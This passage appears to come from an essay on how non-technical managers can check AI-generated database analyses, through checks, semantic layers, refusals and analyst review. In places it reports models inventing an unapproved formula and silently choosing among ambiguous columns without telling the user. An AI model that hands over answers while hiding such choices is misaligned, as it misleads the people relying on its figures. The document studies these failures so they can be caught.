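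One question called for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and dog owners separately, then kept the names on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither has both. This mistake is much easier to see in a table with two Alices than in the code.

After up to three such tables per question, the participants' combined choices identified the right query for 75% of the questions. Codex's first choice was right for 59%, and the database experts who had written the queries also scored 75%. So people without technical skill can judge a query by what it does. But the software chose the revealing cases for them, and the manager would have to find such cases alone.

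Ten random accounts from the billing system have an 89% chance of including at least one trial user, because trials make up a fifth of all accounts. If 3% of customers have a second address that duplicates their payment, ten random customers have only a 26% chance of including one of them. It is better to pick unusual accounts deliberately, such as those of a trial user, a student and someone who pays yearly. These accounts should come from the billing system, because the AI's output won't include customers the query dropped. The manager then adds up the payments by hand and asks the AI to run the same query on those accounts alone. If the AI writes a new query instead, the test provides little evidence about the original.

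| Check | Exposes | Leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down a range | A; B if the range covers the customer count | C | Experiments on charts and auditing |
| Compare with a trusted figure | A and B | C; mistakes that both figures share | Reasoning only |
| Ask for the definition and the rows | B, for someone who knows the rule; sometimes A | C | Tests of models, not of managers |
| Recount a small slice | A; B if the slice includes a trial user | C; rare cases outside the slice | An experiment with slices that software chose |

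People who can read code rarely recount rows either. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), only three of 16 participants compared individual rows with what the task required. Two others said they would build a small test database if they had time.

None of the four checks exposes error C. Asking how many observations the test used would help only a manager who already knew why that number matters.

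### Definitions that the AI system must use

An employer can prevent some errors before they reach the manager by using a semantic layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a formal map from business terms to the tables and calculations behind them. The layer can also limit which joins and filters a query may use. A good one would rule out errors A and B, but it would not prevent the use of an unsuitable statistical test.

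The size of the benefit varies widely between studies. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* tested three models on 99 questions about a retailer. With a short written guide to the data, their accuracy rose from between 45.5% and 50.5% to about 68%, which still left almost a third of the answers wrong. The researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, and they deliberately included questions that depended on quirks of the data.

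Part of that gain came from errors that a shopkeeper would have caught anyway. Without the guide, models often added up daily stock counts as if each day's stock were new, which made the total about a thousand times too large. The guide also specified that "sales" on its own meant online sales, and getting that wrong could easily produce a plausible result. A company should value the guide mainly for preventing less visible errors like this, which a simple accuracy score doesn't separate from the obvious ones.

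In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026), who works at the car services company Cox Automotive, compared supplying definitions with enforcing them. His full system checks each query against the company's rules and sends any query that breaks one back to the model.

| Share of correct results | Invented car dealer data | Real vehicle safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 0% | 65% |
| Approved definitions added | 50% | 68% |
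| Full system with automatic checks | 95% | 100% |

The 0% is less alarming than it looks, because a correct answer required filters that the model could not have inferred, such as counting only closed orders from active dealers. Most of the rise from 50% to 95% must have come from something other than enforcement, since it amounts to 37 more correct answers out of 82 and the checks sent back only nine queries. The full system also received the approved joins, the rules for dates and a statement of which dealers each user was allowed to see, and this extra information appears to have mattered more than enforcement. Enforcement did guarantee that the required filters were present, even with a weak model, but that model still answered only 25% of a harder set of questions correctly.

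Anthropic's account of its own system shows how much upkeep such definitions need. In *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (2026), the company reports that its agent answered at most 21% of its test questions correctly without written instructions. With files describing the tables, the definitions and the steps of an analysis, the agent answered about 95% correctly. Accuracy then fell to about 65% within a month, because the data changed and the files didn't. The company now flags changes to its reporting data that don't update the instructions, and about 90% of changes to its data models include such an update. These accuracy figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, on questions it wrote and checked, and it cautions that such tests don't measure accuracy in daily use. The drop to 65% is more believable, though, because Anthropic had little reason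 to publicise it.

Anthropic also tried having an AI model write the definitions from raw tables and past queries. These definitions looked plausible but contained the same ambiguities the company wanted to remove, and accuracy was worse than with a smaller set curated by people. At OpenAI, Xu and colleagues have domain experts describe what tables and columns mean and list their known problems. Writing down this kind of information may be the most productive use of domain knowledge in self-service analytics. A manager who writes "free trials do not count" once can prevent error B in every later query, instead of having to notice it each time when reviewing answers.

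### Refusing questions that the data can't answer

A semantic layer may also change how a system fails. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) cites a test by dbt Labs, another seller, in which accuracy was 72.7% with a semantic layer and 64.5% without one. The layer answered the questions its definitions covered and no others. If its failures are mostly refusals, as *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* reports of dbt's tests, that matters more to a manager than the eight-point gain, because a refusal is inconvenient but visible.

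Users often ask questions that an AI tool should decline or ask them to clarify. In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study of a commercial product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic. Saxer and colleagues had GPT-4o draft unanswerable questions about a cancer research database, then reviewed the drafts by hand and settled on 80, ten in each of eight categories. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, instructions on when to decline. When the instructions included examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions, the model recognised about 80% of the test questions as unanswerable.

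The model was almost perfect at recognising questions about information the database had no column for. It recognised only half of the questions about missing values, such as one about genes in "Martian cancer tissues", because a list of columns doesn't show which values they contain. When several columns could fit, as in a request for a gene's "score", it recognised only three in ten and usually picked one column without comment. These questions lead to definition errors like error B. A newer model might do better, although current models still leave many such choices unmentioned.

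Automatic repair can make this worse. When Saxer and colleagues let the model correct any query that crashed, the crashes disappeared, but the number of wrong results went up. Unlike a crash, a wrong result gives a manager no sign that anything failed.

Saxer and colleagues' interface shows the user the SQL, the table of results, a short answer and any error messages. If it declines a question, it explains why and suggests how to improve the question. A cancer researcher who can't read SQL could still check the table for a gene that doesn't belong there and forward the query to a colleague who can read it. Saxer and colleagues expect this to make checking easy for domain experts, but they tested only the model, not its users. Virk and Liu found that stepwise explanations clearly helped with only one flaw, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

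Telling a model to refuse doesn't work reliably. *LatentRefusal* (2026) warns that such refusals are sensitive to wording and can fail exactly when the model is making something up. In Pillai's hardest test, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs, although the company's list of approved measures had none. Many managers would have welcomed the answer, since the usual formula is well known. A system that refuses everything off the list will also reject reasonable questions, and one of Pillai's simpler systems rejected several that it could have answered.

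Limits on access don't depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic's chat agent can read only approved tables, according to Peng and Zhao, and tells the user when a question needs other data. Another option is a rule against guessing. Bitrise's *Data Mage* describes a software company's internal agent that is instructed to ask one focused question if a request is ambiguous. This takes the user a few seconds longer than OpenAI's method of proceeding with a default, but it adds the manager's knowledge of the firm to the query before the system produces an answer.

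Some systems also withhold numbers they can't reproduce, as in *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026). This guards against invented figures but wouldn't catch error B, which produces the same wrong count every time.

### Which answers should go to an analyst?

Definitions and refusals don't address error C, and a technical colleague can't review everything. Suppose the staff ask 500 questions a week and 5% of the answers are wrong. Reviewing every answer at ten minutes each would take 83 hours. If a tenth of the questions account for 40% of the errors, reviewing only those answers would take a little over eight hours and cover 10 of the 25 errors. At the hypothetical 55% detection rate used earlier for procedure errors, the reviewer would find five or six of those 10. This approach depends on correctly identifying which kinds of question are most likely to produce errors.

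The experiments suggest a few candidates: comparisons that report a significant difference, forecasts, and causal claims, all of which depend on statistical choices that managers can't see. Under Anthropic's template, its agent sends pricing recommendations and claims about root causes to the responsible team, and the company requires a person to approve anything that goes to its leadership. Each answer also has a footer stating whether the figure came from an approved definition or a raw table, how recent the data are, and who is responsible for them. Managers can use the footer to decide what to forward even if they don't understand the query.

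Anthropic also has a second AI agent challenge each answer, which raised accuracy on its test questions by 6% but made answers take 72% longer. The company still has no robust solution for answers that are wrong but plausible. Its monitoring relies partly on users' complaints and corrections, which can't reveal an error nobody noticed. Peng and Zhao recommend keeping the agent in shared channels, where a colleague who knows something relevant can join in. This might supply the missing knowledge with little extra effort, if the right person happens to be reading.

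### Whom to train, and in what

There is little evidence that a short statistics course would help managers catch errors in AI-generated analyses. Virk and Liu treated their participants' skills as fixed and left training to future research, and BCG's consultants retained no measurable technical knowledge after working with ChatGPT. Teaching analysts the business takes less time because there are fewer of them. If a firm has 200 managers and three analysts, a two-day statistics course for the managers takes 3,200 working hours, while giving each analyst a full week with the sales and finance departments takes 120.

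Analysts and managers also have different things to learn. An analyst can learn in a minute that trials don't count as customers, but a manager needs much longer to learn when observations are independent. It is harder to teach an analyst to recognize what an analysis has left out. Among the accountants who advised on closing a store, those who noticed more of the missing costs had years of experience with that kind of decision, which an analyst won't get from a week in the sales department.

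The bigger difficulty is that the analyst isn't there when the manager reads the answer. Business training for analysts therefore helps mainly by improving the definitions they write, the approved tables they build and their reviews of risky questions. Managers need less statistics than a course would teach, but enough to use the checks and refer everything else to an analyst. They need to know what one row represents, that a join can count things twice, and that an analyst should review any result described as "significant".

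They could also practise finding the cause of a surprising result. *Inside Out* (2025) says statisticians have paid little attention to this skill, and describes exercises in which students work backwards from an unexpected result to possible causes, such as a coding error or an outlier. A firm could build similar exercises from its own past mistakes, though nobody seems to have tested whether such exercises help managers catch more errors in AI analyses.

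### Should companies restrict self-service use?

The case for restriction is that these users are the least able to notice procedure errors, and that the safeguards leave many silent errors in place. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) advises companies to ask whether a model is good and predictable enough to reduce checking work rather than add to it. An impressive demonstration or a high average score doesn't show this, and the study sets no threshold for when a system is ready.

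The case against forbidding some questions is that they rarely go to a statistician instead. Xu and colleagues at OpenAI say that their agent answers in minutes what used to take days, and a manager who has to wait days may decide without any analysis. Or the manager may build a spreadsheet that nobody checks, and Powell and colleagues' audits found many errors in working spreadsheets. Anthropic says that closed-off environments with a fixed set of data often don't cover the many unusual questions people have, and lead teams to build their own competing metrics. Both companies sell AI models, so they have an interest in this argument, but it doesn't depend on their figures. No published study seems to have measured whether managers make better decisions with the AI system than with whatever they would otherwise use, which is what a company needs to know.

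A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on the decision. Suppose a correct answer gains the firm G compared with having no analysis, a wrong one costs it L, and a share p of the answers are wrong. Using the system pays on average if

(1 − p)·G > p·L

If 5% of answers are wrong, acting on an answer is worthwhile on average as long as a wrong one does less than 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. With 35% wrong, as in Anthropic's tests after a month without upkeep, the limit falls to about 1.9 times. A manager looking for ideas about which customers to call loses little if the list is poor, but one about to raise prices for 40,000 customers could lose far more from a wrong answer than they would gain from a right one.

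This favours restricting certain uses over excluding certain people. GitHub's *How we built an internal data analytics agent* describes such an approach. Any employee can ask the agent exploratory questions, such as which group of users keeps using a feature longest, but the company doesn't treat it as a reporting tool or a replacement for dashboards. The weakness of such a rule is that people reuse figures for other purposes. A manager may ask a question out of curiosity, paste the answer into a slide, and later find it in the budget. A company that adopts the rule would also have to require that any AI-generated figure in a budget or board paper keep its source label and carry the name of the person who checked it.
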